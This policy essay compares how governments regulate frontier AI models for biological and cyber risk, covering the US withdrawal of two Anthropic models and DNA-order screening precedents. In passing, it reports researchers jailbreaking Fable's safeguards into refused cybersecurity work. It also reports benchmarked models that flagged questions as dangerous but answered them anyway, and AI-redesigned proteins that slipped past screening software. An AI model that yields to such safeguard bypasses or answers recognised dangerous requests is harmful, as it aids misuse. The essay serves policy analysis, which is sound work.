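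The UK has no general law on advanced models. Its AI Security Institute tests them by agreement, often before release, and gives the results to the developer. In 2026 the government added an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in computing, model access and support from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the official text reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer. The lab will first use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up vaccines and treatments, rather than test models for danger. This protection has an advantage over any rule on models because it works equally well whichever country's model an attacker used. But up to two-thirds of the lab's support comes from two American companies, and in June the US government showed that it could switch off their newest models.

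China's binding AI rules deal largely with risks other than biological weapons, which it addresses in voluntary guidance. Under measures in force since 2023, a company generally has to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering a chatbot to the public in mainland China. Among other criteria, the national standard for these assessments sets a minimum of 90% acceptable answers in a sample. It lists 31 risks, mostly about political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and personal rights. Biological weapons appear in the AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0, from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Since its first version in 2024, the framework has warned that AI could help non-experts obtain such weapons and has advised developers to keep sensitive data about them out of training. Developers face no penalty for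 ignoring it. The 2023 measures also don't appear to apply to companies that only publish model weights for foreigners to download, which is the Chinese activity that matters most to other countries.

None of these rules sets a public biological threshold. California, New York and the EU's code instead require each developer to decide in advance what would be too dangerous. The legal duties have therefore become more similar, but the thresholds are still the ones that Anterola and colleagues found impossible to reconcile.

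### How the United States withdrew two models

The US government had largely left AI developers alone until April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company withheld it from the public. The announcement probably helped change the government's approach, according to ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026). In May the federal test centre, CAISI, agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release.

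On June 2, President Trump signed an order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told several agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before letting other trusted partners use it. The developers and the government would choose those partners together. The order says it doesn't create a licensing requirement, and it doesn't mention biology.

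Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department took the much more forceful step of directing Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. and switched both models off for everyone that evening because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Fable had been on sale for only a few days.

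The government gave no public explanation for the order. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* traces it to reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's AI safeguards and made it do cybersecurity work it should have refused. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the flaws Fable found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It added that the US government and the UK's institute had both helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. An anonymous White House official called the export controls a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* cautions that outside accounts are mostly second-hand. Much of the information also comes from people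 with a stake in the dispute.

The legal basis was weak. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. It also treated access to a model as an export of the model. Fable's users receive answers but never see the weights, and the Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these export rules. The government's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. But the rules don't normally treat the mere possibility of extracting technology as releasing it. A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenged the order on these grounds.

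On June 26 the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5, and on June 30 it withdrew the controls. Fable returned worldwide on July 1, nineteen days after the shutdown, but Mythos stayed limited to approved American organisations. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that, in exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* adds that the company put new filters on Fable and agreed to let the government evaluate models and their safeguards before release. The Commerce Department kept the right to reconsider, according to Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*.

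On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said it was doing so at the government's request. The administration cleared a wider launch on July 8. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a nominally voluntary framework is not really voluntary for a company that has just seen what happened to a rival. That reading is reasonable, but OpenAI may also have had its own reasons for caution.

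US officials finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline, but the administration did not publish it. The framework covers tests of hacking ability (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). In October, Conner still could not establish which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments (2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The second uncertainty matters for harmonisation because the UK's institute can run a joint test only if American companies are allowed to give it the model.

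### The federal test centre

CAISI played a surprisingly small role. It is part of the Commerce Department, which sent the June letter, and it already had an agreement to test Anthropic's models. Yet the department did not publicly cite a CAISI result when it withdrew them. The June 2 order also gives the decision about covered models to the NSA and lists NIST, CAISI's parent body, only among those to consult.

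The centre, which began as the US AI Safety Institute, has changed its name twice. In 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety", as MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* notes. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), presumably following an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the government. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) covers the order's effects on NASA.

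Its work on dangerous science has continued under the new names. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions, written with the company Scale AI, that could serve good or bad purposes. About 30 leading models answered roughly half of them correctly, and the best model answered about 67%. The models often identified a question as potentially dangerous but still answered it. Scale AI had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

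The government chose chemistry as the first subject. The partnership began in February 2025, so the first benchmark took well over a year, and there is no biological one yet. NIST's consortium of outside experts has a group on chemical and biological security, which will share insights on new ways to measure these risks, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. So the United States has people who could help write a public biological standard, but it has put its new framework elsewhere.

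### Acting first without a published standard

The June episode was about hacking, so it can't show whether strict biosecurity rules work. It does show that a leading country can act quickly and that acting in secret has disadvantages.

The clear advantage was speed, which no international agreement could have matched. Within hours of a single government letter, users in every country lost access to two of the world's most capable models, and in under three weeks the government had new commitments from the models' developer, Anthropic. The letter also affected more people than the government had asked for. Siegmann and Anderljung expected a rule to spread when a company can't cheaply keep two versions of a product, and Anthropic had no way to separate foreigners from Americans.

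But the order didn't set a standard that other governments could adopt. To apply the same rule, a country would have needed to know how serious a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) must be to trigger it, how to test for that and what repair is enough. Anthropic argued that new releases would stop across the industry if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall. The letter that ended the controls didn't set these criteria for the next company either. Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared way to rate the severity of jailbreaks only after the controls ended. If that effort succeeds, it could produce the first draft of a common standard, written by companies rather than by the government that acted first.

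Bloomfield and colleagues had instead recommended public thresholds set in advance, so the episode is weak evidence against their proposal and stronger evidence against acting without such thresholds. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing regime, because the decision was arbitrary and came after release. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a law with a clear and fair process. Undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026).

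*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, takes a more favourable view of the June 2 order. It argues that the order creates a government test for identifying when a model has become dangerous, which a workable mandatory system would need. I think this is right about the test, but a classified threshold can't serve as a common minimum standard. The United States might share it with close allies but is very unlikely to share it with China. Biological test questions have to stay secret, but a government can publish who must submit a model, what happens to the model and how to appeal without revealing the questions.

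An existing dispute between the administration and Anthropic is another reason not to generalize too much from the episode. The two were already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, after a quarrel about military uses of its models. Transformer's writer suspected that the June order continued that feud. Duncan (2026) reported in *The Washington Post* that a bipartisan group of House members asked whether rival companies should expect similar treatment. If the order was partly meant to punish Anthropic, it is weak evidence of how a government would treat a dangerous model from a company it liked.

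### What it meant for foreign users

As far as is publicly known, allies had no warning of the US decision. Key (2026), in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, pointed out that British companies, public services and security bodies that build American models into their systems could lose them overnight. The harm was small this time because the models were new. Britain's position was especially awkward because its own institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the US government cut off British users, and this cooperation gave the UK no say in the decision.

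European governments responded mainly by talking about independence. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron warned that an American ability to "turn off the switch" would hurt both the economies that rely on American AI and the companies that sell it (National Law Review, *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*). The European Commission said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners (The Decoder, *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*). Some researchers wanted a joint European effort to build models, while Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. The debate continued in October, when the head of the Alan Turing Institute said that the UK needed AI that nobody abroad could cut off (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*).

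This reaction matters more for biosecurity than the nineteen days. If allies respond to American controls by building or adopting models the United States does not control, later American rules will reach fewer users, and displacement will rise. The National Law Review notes that many supposedly independent projects start from someone else's model. Singapore's SEA-LION and the United Arab Emirates' K2 Think both use versions of Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. A government that drops American models to protect its sovereignty may therefore end up with a Chinese base model and whatever safeguards it has.

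So far there has been more talk of this than action. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* found that most European businesses still put performance first and continued to rely on American suppliers. One short shutdown may not have been enough to change their minds, but repeated shutdowns could be.

### China's draft export controls

In October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including those for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and future open-source exports would go through simplified licensing.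 The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk reported that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

The two countries' measures nearly mirror each other:

| | US order of June 2026 | China's draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Unpublished letter to one company | Published list for all exporters |
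| Foreigners' use of a hosted model | Blocked without a licence | Outside the controls |
| Moving a model abroad | Licence required | Licence required for restricted models |
| Open-weight models | Not involved | Simplified licensing; exempt if already public |
| Stated concern | National security, with no details | Control of technology, including misuse |

Foreign companies and governments can read and respond to the Chinese draft before it takes effect, which they could not do with the American letter. However, the draft would do little about the biological risk from Chinese chatbots, because foreigners could keep using them and developers cannot control weights they have already published, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

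Licensing open-source exports could matter more in the long run. A Chinese ministry might have to make a formal decision before a company publishes weights, while control is still possible. The draft, as reported, does not tie this decision to a biological test, so China would have to add one. The word "simplified" also suggests that China intends to approve most releases quickly.

The United States has an older rule that would work at the same point. A January 2025 regulation requires a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, which is refused by default for countries outside a short list of allies. The Harvard Law Review describes the regulation as rescinded. The National Law Review, in a more detailed account, says the government announced in May 2025 that it would stop enforcing the rule but never removed the text. The rule does not apply to models whose weights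 are already public.

### Whether the rules have converged

The rules have converged most clearly on the size of model they cover. California, New York and South Korea all use a threshold of 10^26 operations, a figure that first appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the figure remains in the other laws. This supports the idea that a country that acts first provides a template for others, even if it later reverses its policy.

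Governments have agreed most closely on limits for training compute, though the limits still differ. If Heron, the invented chatbot from earlier, took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, the EU's duties would apply to it but those of the other three would not. The biological models for which Epoch AI found estimates all fall below the four limits, so the limits may be of little use for biosecurity. The EU's rules might exclude these models even if they were above its limit, because the Commission's guidelines describe general-purpose models mainly as those that produce language, images or video.

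New York shows how convergence can weaken the stricter rule. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's law. The rewrite gave companies nearly uniform duties in two large states, but it removed the ban, which was the only provision that could have stopped a release.

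Incident reporting rules have broadly converged. If someone used a covered model to cause deaths, its developer would have 72 hours to tell New York once that state's law takes effect. It would have 15 days to tell California, or 24 hours if more lives were in immediate danger, and ten days to report under the EU's code. These differences inconvenience companies but hardly threaten safety. A bigger problem is that a misuse attempt that AI safeguards blocked without harm to anyone would probably not count as an incident under any of the three. Such attempts are the best available evidence of how often people try to misuse models (the N in the risk formula) and where they go next.

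Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries as of August 2026. Most had suitable institutions, but fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and fewer than 30% had a reasonably stable capacity to control how models are deployed.

Testing before release is also becoming normal, although each government tests for something different. The new American framework tests for hacking, Chinese regulators check mainly content, and the EU's code covers four broad dangers. The Network's guidance on methods may make two governments' scores easier to compare, but it doesn't make them test for the same danger.

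It is hard to say how much of this similarity the laws caused. Anthropic and OpenAI had published policies for testing models against danger thresholds by the end of 2023, before any of these duties applied, and 16 companies promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in 2024. California and the EU's code partly turned those promises into obligations. A company that follows California's law in Europe may be doing what it did before. What Mythos could do to software prompted the sudden American interest in pre-release tests, which might have come about without any foreign example.

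### Whether companies apply one rule everywhere

Some duties affect other countries even though nobody decided that they should. When California makes a developer publish its safety plan, people in every country can read it. A developer that has tested a model for the EU's AI Office has no reason to repeat the tests for customers elsewhere. When Fable returned in July, its new filters applied to users worldwide, so an American demand strengthened safeguards in countries that had not asked for the change. This differed slightly from the Brussels effect, because the demand came from the developer's own government.

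Access is easier to vary by country, as the continued limits on Mythos 5 show. A biosecurity rule that admits only vetted users could likewise have a different list of approved institutions in each country. Such a rule would protect against misuse, but a government that admits only its own nationals would also shut out foreign researchers who work on vaccines and outbreak detection. Mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's approved users, would help those researchers, but none of the rules in the table provides for it.

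### Whether companies or users have moved

There is more evidence of delayed releases than of relocated ones. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would withhold from the EU a model that handles images and text, because of what it called the unpredictable regulatory environment there. Its main worry was the use of personal data in training, so the case provides little evidence about safety rules. Keeping a product out of a strict market also inconveniences people there without changing the risk in countries with laxer rules. OpenAI waited twelve days between the limited and wide releases of GPT-5.6, but that delay was in its home country and at the request of its own government.

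No leading developer is known to have moved its work abroad to avoid a rule on dangerous capabilities. Companies have so far lobbied and sued instead. xAI, for example, challenged Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination in court, and the US Justice Department joined the case on its side. Moving would bring little benefit because the EU and South Korea apply their rules to foreign companies that serve their markets. It would also mean leaving behind staff, investors and data centres. Small academic developers of biological models could move more easily, but they have had no reason to, since none of these laws covers them.

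It is hard to tell how many users switched to Chinese models because of the June shutdown. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by a risk consultancy, warned that American limits could help Chinese developers win foreign markets. The National Law Review reports that by mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. That share doesn't show that the shutdown caused anyone to switch, since Chinese models were cheaper, could be downloaded, and had been growing in use for more than a year. Z.ai also released GLM-5.2 in June, so even a jump in Chinese use that month would have had two possible causes.

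The shutdown would have been a poor measure of displacement in biosecurity anyway. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers could switch to a slightly older one. Nearly all of these customers were ordinary users with work to do. Someone a chatbot has refused to help with a biological weapon has different reasons to look elsewhere, and may be more persistent or more afraid of leaving a trail.

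The laws are too new to settle the matter. The Commission has had its powers for four months, New York's law has not started, and South Korea has not begun issuing fines. Models improved so much over the same period that a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. Comparing developers would be better. If those that signed the EU's code began commissioning more independent biological tests after August 2026 and otherwise similar developers did not, the code would be a likely cause. But only a handful of companies make such models, and the more careful ones were probably the most willing to sign.

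## Biological precedents: genetic engineering rules and DNA-order screening

AI laws are too new to show whether strict rules spread to other countries, but there are two older precedents in biology. In the 1970s, governments had to control genetic engineering before anyone knew how dangerous it was. For the past twenty years, governments and the companies that make DNA to order have had to decide who may buy it.

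### Genetic engineering in the 1970s

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different sources, often different organisms. In July 1974, soon after the technique appeared, American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks. No law backed the request, but as far as anyone knows, researchers in all countries complied.

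In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists and many from abroad, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to end the pause on most genetic engineering experiments and to match laboratory precautions to the estimated danger. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research, turned this approach into guidelines in 1976. These set four levels of physical containment and, for riskier work, called for weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The guidelines bound only researchers with federal money. Several bills to extend them to private companies failed in Congress in the late 1970s, though most companies said they would follow them anyway. The guidelines still apply, and *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) notes that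 NIH renamed them in 2013 to make clear that they cover synthetic DNA.

A British government working party reported shortly before Asilomar, and in 1976 the government set up the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, which judged experiments case by case and included trade unionists as well as scientists. From 1978, workplace-safety regulations required both universities and companies to notify the authorities of genetic manipulation work. British advisers relied more on sealed rooms and less on weakened bacteria than NIH did, so the same experiment could need different precautions in Britain and the United States.

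Most other countries borrowed from the American or British system. Canada, Japan and much of western Europe had such guidelines by about 1980, without a treaty. The European Commission wanted more uniformity. In 1978 it proposed a binding law requiring researchers to get permission for genetic engineering research, but in 1982 the member states settled for a recommendation that each country register the research.

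By then the rules were already loosening. NIH relaxed its requirements in 1979 and several more times over the next few years, Britain adopted a less demanding scheme at about the same time, and other countries followed. The feared accidents had not happened, and new experiments suggested that the risks were lower than people had thought. Competition also contributed, because scientists in each country could point to easier conditions elsewhere. The historian Susan Wright, who compared the American and British systems in *Molecular Politics* (1994), attributes much of the loosening to commercial and competitive pressure. Countries that adopt a leading country's strict rules may also follow it when it relaxes them.

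There is little sign that laboratories moved abroad to escape the rules. A Harvard team racing to clone the human insulin gene did take its work to England in 1978, but it went to comply with the American guidelines, which required a high-containment laboratory. It had none suitable at home, so it used one at Porton Down. Genentech, the Californian company that won the race, made its insulin gene chemically, a method the guidelines did not then cover. Changing method was an easier way to avoid the rule than moving abroad. Developers could likewise change their methods to avoid rules that apply only to AI models trained with a certain amount of computing power.

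The episode favours acting first, but the conditions were unusually good. The scientists who would have to follow the rules, including foreign scientists, had helped write them. Most of the work took place in fairly few laboratories that depended on public money. Countries stopped agreeing once genetic engineering produced crops that farmers wanted to export. The European Community passed special laws on genetically modified organisms in 1990, while the United States regulated the products mostly under existing laws. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina took the EU to the World Trade Organization over stalled approvals, and in 2006 they won much of their case.

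### The pause on gain-of-function research

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for research that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. People call this gain-of-function research, although the term also covers much harmless work. The government also asked privately funded researchers to pause such work voluntarily. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when it had a new review process in place.

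No other major funder is known to have declared a matching pause. Nobody seems to have measured whether foreign laboratories took up the experiments that American ones had postponed, so the case is not evidence for or against displacement. The pause reached other countries only through American grants. Even when a funding rule reaches a foreign laboratory, its effect depends on how the funder's officials interpret its definitions. In 2016, for example, NIH decided that the pause did not cover coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which was receiving American money through a New York non-profit.

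The United States has since tried to extend its use of funding conditions. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), NIH's director Jay Bhattacharya listed international research without appropriate oversight among the work that the new policy treats as too risky to pursue. A foreign laboratory that wants American money must therefore satisfy American officials about its oversight, but a laboratory funded elsewhere need not. For AI, a similar condition could reach academics who build biological models on public grants, but it would have little effect on companies that raise their money from investors.

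### How a supplier checks an order

Most laboratories order long pieces of DNA from companies, which make them from a sequence the laboratory sends. The danger that someone could use synthetic DNA to build a virus became public in 2002, when scientists in New York State made infectious poliovirus without starting from any live virus. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a harmless fragment of the smallpox genome and had it delivered to a house in London.

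Suppliers screen DNA orders by checking both the sequence and the customer. Epstein and colleagues describe the usual procedure. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of regulated pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, an expert reviews the order and accepts it, rejects it or asks for more information about the buyer. The supplier also checks every customer's name, institution and address against government lists of prohibited buyers. Anyone who orders a sequence of concern (one linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin) has to explain what it is for and show that the work is legitimate. Under American guidance, the supplier should call the FBI if doubts remain.

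Screening software is now cheap or free, but experts' time is not, and it takes up a growing share of the price as DNA gets cheaper. Screening also delays some orders and makes suppliers lose others. Gammack, who runs the American DNA supplier Ansa Biotechnologies, complains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a supplier that skips the checks may win the business. He wants Congress to make the checks compulsory.

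The checks are also far from perfect. In a 2024 test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that 36 of 38 suppliers would ship disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. The industry's consortium called the study misleading, saying the suppliers knew that the orders came from people connected with prominent MIT laboratories. But Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, say the buyer was a fictitious organisation with no laboratory. If the consortium is right, the study tested suppliers' trust in a famous university more than their ability to recognise a dangerous order. Even then, the two sides' disagreement about what a proper check should have caught would still matter.

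In October 2025, a team that included Microsoft and two large DNA suppliers showed that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that some screening software missed them. The team helped write a patch, after which the software flagged all but 3% of such orders. Zakaria and colleagues report that later tests still found differences between screening tools.

### How the suppliers agreed on a standard

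DNA suppliers tried to harmonise their screening before governments imposed binding rules. Seven companies formed a consortium in 2006, partly for safety and partly to prevent clumsy laws, but it relied on volunteers and faded away. In 2009 a group of German suppliers was finishing a code of conduct under which experts would review suspicious matches. Two of the largest suppliers, one German and one American, then announced a rival approach, leading to what *Nature* called a "standards war". Under their approach, software alone would compare orders with a regularly updated list of worrying sequences, which was faster and cheaper but would have caught fewer suspicious orders.

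The two companies sponsoring the cheap standard dropped it within months, after critics pointed out that it was weaker than what many companies already did. In November 2009 they and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol closely resembled the German code and kept its use of human experts. The US health department published draft guidance eight days later. Some in the industry thought the final version, issued in 2010, was less strict than what they were already doing.

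This is a success for harmonisation, achieved in a few months by a small number of companies that cared about their reputation. The common standard did not lead careful suppliers to lower their own standards, but it bound only those that chose to join. ChinaTalk notes that the IGSC depends on members' fees and goodwill, and cannot inspect or punish suppliers outside it.

The international standard ISO 20688-2 followed in 2024. It applies to double-stranded DNA and requires suppliers to identify their customers. It also covers screening for harmful sequences of 50 base pairs (the units of DNA) or more. The American standards agency NIST led the US delegation that helped write it. As with the Network's guidance on AI testing, a leading country contributed its experience and others accepted a shared text. No country has to adopt an ISO standard, though a law or purchasing rule can refer to it.

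Two free tools make compliance easier. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, offers the Common Mechanism, open-source screening software that experts from four continents helped to design. Zakaria and colleagues, one of whom works for IBBIS, say IBBIS chose Switzerland so that no country would see the tool as a rival's. The second tool, SecureDNA, encrypts both the customer's order and the list of dangerous sequences, then compares the encrypted versions. The supplier learns whether there is a match but can't read the list, and the customer's design stays private. Government institutes that test AI models have no equally practical way to let outsiders use a secret set of biology questions without seeing the questions.

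DNA suppliers still don't agree on which sequences count as dangerous. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a paper about the Common Mechanism, warns that companies have compiled their lists independently, so a customer turned away by one supplier may succeed with another. An industry group set up in 2024 to define such sequences had published a plan by mid-2026 but no agreed test set. After fifteen years of common procedures, the industry was in about the same position as AI evaluators, who share methods but haven't agreed on a threshold.

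### What the market figures measure

Writers on the remaining gap often say that suppliers with about 80% of the world's capacity already screen. ChinaTalk uses the figure without a source. An older NTI page gives it as an estimate of IGSC members' share of the DNA synthesis market, and infers that about one order in five goes unscreened. The consortium has long described its members in similar terms, so the figure probably began as an industry estimate. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) claims only that the members have the majority of capacity.

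Capacity, market share and share of orders can differ, since a few large companies may make most of the DNA by length or value while many small ones handle a larger share of the orders. The consortium's figure also covers only genes, which are long pieces. Short pieces, called oligonucleotides, are a separate market, and suppliers have screened them much less.

Of more than 700 DNA suppliers on a world map compiled by IBBIS, only 69, or about 10%, have screening that an outsider can identify, though some of the others may screen without advertising it. Researchers whom IBBIS interviewed in 15 African countries said their suppliers did little or no screening. Zakaria and colleagues blame the lack of screening on missing laws, cost and unclear rules more than on opposition.

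ChinaTalk also states, again without a source, that China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers. This is a share of companies, not of production capacity. If it refers to something like the IBBIS map, it means about 240 firms, a few of which are very large and already screen orders. The figure therefore doesn't show that a third of the world's DNA comes from China, much less that a third goes unscreened.

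The difference between the share of companies and the share of capacity matters when governments set goals. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They work for Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects. Anyone who confused this target with the 80% figure for capacity would think the world had nearly met it.

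Even at the higher figure, someone could find a supplier that doesn't screen by trying several. Suppose they try five, chosen at random in proportion to size, and every supplier that screens would refuse. If 80% screen, the chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If 95% screen, it is about 77%. Getting the last few suppliers to screen therefore matters a great deal, as under Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule.

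But in the same example, the first supplier flags the order four times in five, and if it reports the order and the police follow up, trying other suppliers becomes dangerous for the buyer. A voluntary system leaves much of this reporting to the supplier's discretion, and reporting customers is awkward for a business that depends on their trust.

### American policy from 2024 to 2026

The United States relied on voluntary guidance until 2024, when the White House published a framework that required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders. Suppliers could declare their own compliance. Screening was to begin with sequences of at least 200 nucleotides (the single units of a DNA or RNA strand) in April 2025 and extend to those of at least 50 in October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

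President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025, before NIST had written the technical specifications. On 5 May, nine days after the purchasing rule was due to start, a new order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The replacement took 18 months. Epstein and colleagues describe the 2024 framework as rescinded, while the health department's ASPR page, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, said only that agencies would revise or replace it. Some researchers were no longer sure whether even the older voluntary guidance applied.

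In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory. Nobel laureates, former security officials and executives of DNA companies also signed it (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). The letter calls the evidence on AI's present contribution to biological threats "genuinely mixed" and argues that screening makes sense regardless, which probably explains why Sayash Kapoor, a well-known sceptic of AI hype, could sign it. The letter asks for rules in the United States and does not mention other countries.

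The White House issued its new policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main duties:

- Anyone with federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA in the user's own laboratory) from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must check orders of 50 or more nucleotides with software that NIST has verified, check their customers and keep records for at least eight years.
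- NIST writes the standards, maintains the list of sequences of concern and tests suppliers by trying to get past their checks.
- Those who run the screening software report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers report doubts they can't resolve.
- A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

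The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It is much stronger than the 2024 framework because NIST will check what suppliers used to declare for themselves. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, says that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, calls this change real progress but doubts that NIST will get enough money to do so much work in so little time. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins adds that the policy does nothing about other ways to obtain or alter a pathogen.

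The larger gap is that the screening requirement, like NIH's 1976 rules, covers only federally funded research. Private laboratories, companies and individuals may still buy from any supplier, and about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. People who intend harm are also unlikely to be buying with federal grants. Kevin Esvelt, whose MIT group ran the influenza test, hopes that suppliers will find it simplest to check every customer, but they are not required to.

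Two bills would close this gap. The Senate bill, S. 3741, would have the Commerce Department require every DNA supplier to screen orders and customers, as Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* explains. It would also create a NIST site for testing biosecurity tools and order a review of overlapping federal powers. The House bill, H.R. 10197, keeps the screening requirement and the federal list of sequences but drops the testing site and the review. Both bills have bipartisan sponsors, and some large suppliers support the Senate version. NTI wants Congress to merge the two and pass the result early in its next term. Until a law passes, a future president can weaken the current policy as easily as this president replaced the previous policy.

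### Rules elsewhere

| Place | Main instrument | Who must screen | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | National policy of November 2026 | Suppliers that want to sell to federal grantees | In force in stages until October 2027 |
| UK | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Nobody; the guidance is voluntary | Published |
| EU | Proposed Biotech Act of December 2025 | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | Adoption expected in 2027 |
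| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Suppliers, under rules a regulator would write | Stalled in early 2026 |
| China | No national screening rule | Nobody by law; some large suppliers do so as IGSC members | No proposal known |

The wording of a leading country's rules can survive elsewhere after the country's own policy lapses. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, note that the British guidance closely resembles American guidance from 2023. The British guidance stayed in place while the United States spent 18 months without a working framework of its own. The computing threshold in President Biden's AI order likewise survives in other laws.

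The EU has proposed stricter rules than the United States. Its proposal would cover private as well as public buyers, require member states to audit suppliers and allow fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue. If the EU adopts it before Congress acts, the EU will have the strictest rule of any large market, and American suppliers that sell there will have to follow it. New Zealand's screening provisions were at risk because the governing parties could not agree on the many other changes to genetic modification rules in the same bill.

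China has no national requirement to screen DNA orders, but ChinaTalk cites an article of the country's Biosecurity Law that requires state bodies to monitor the acquisition and transfer of organisms and materials that terrorists could use. The government could plausibly base a screening rule on this article. Customer checks may also be easier in China than in most countries, because it already verifies the identity of most of its population.

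### Can access to the American market replace a treaty?

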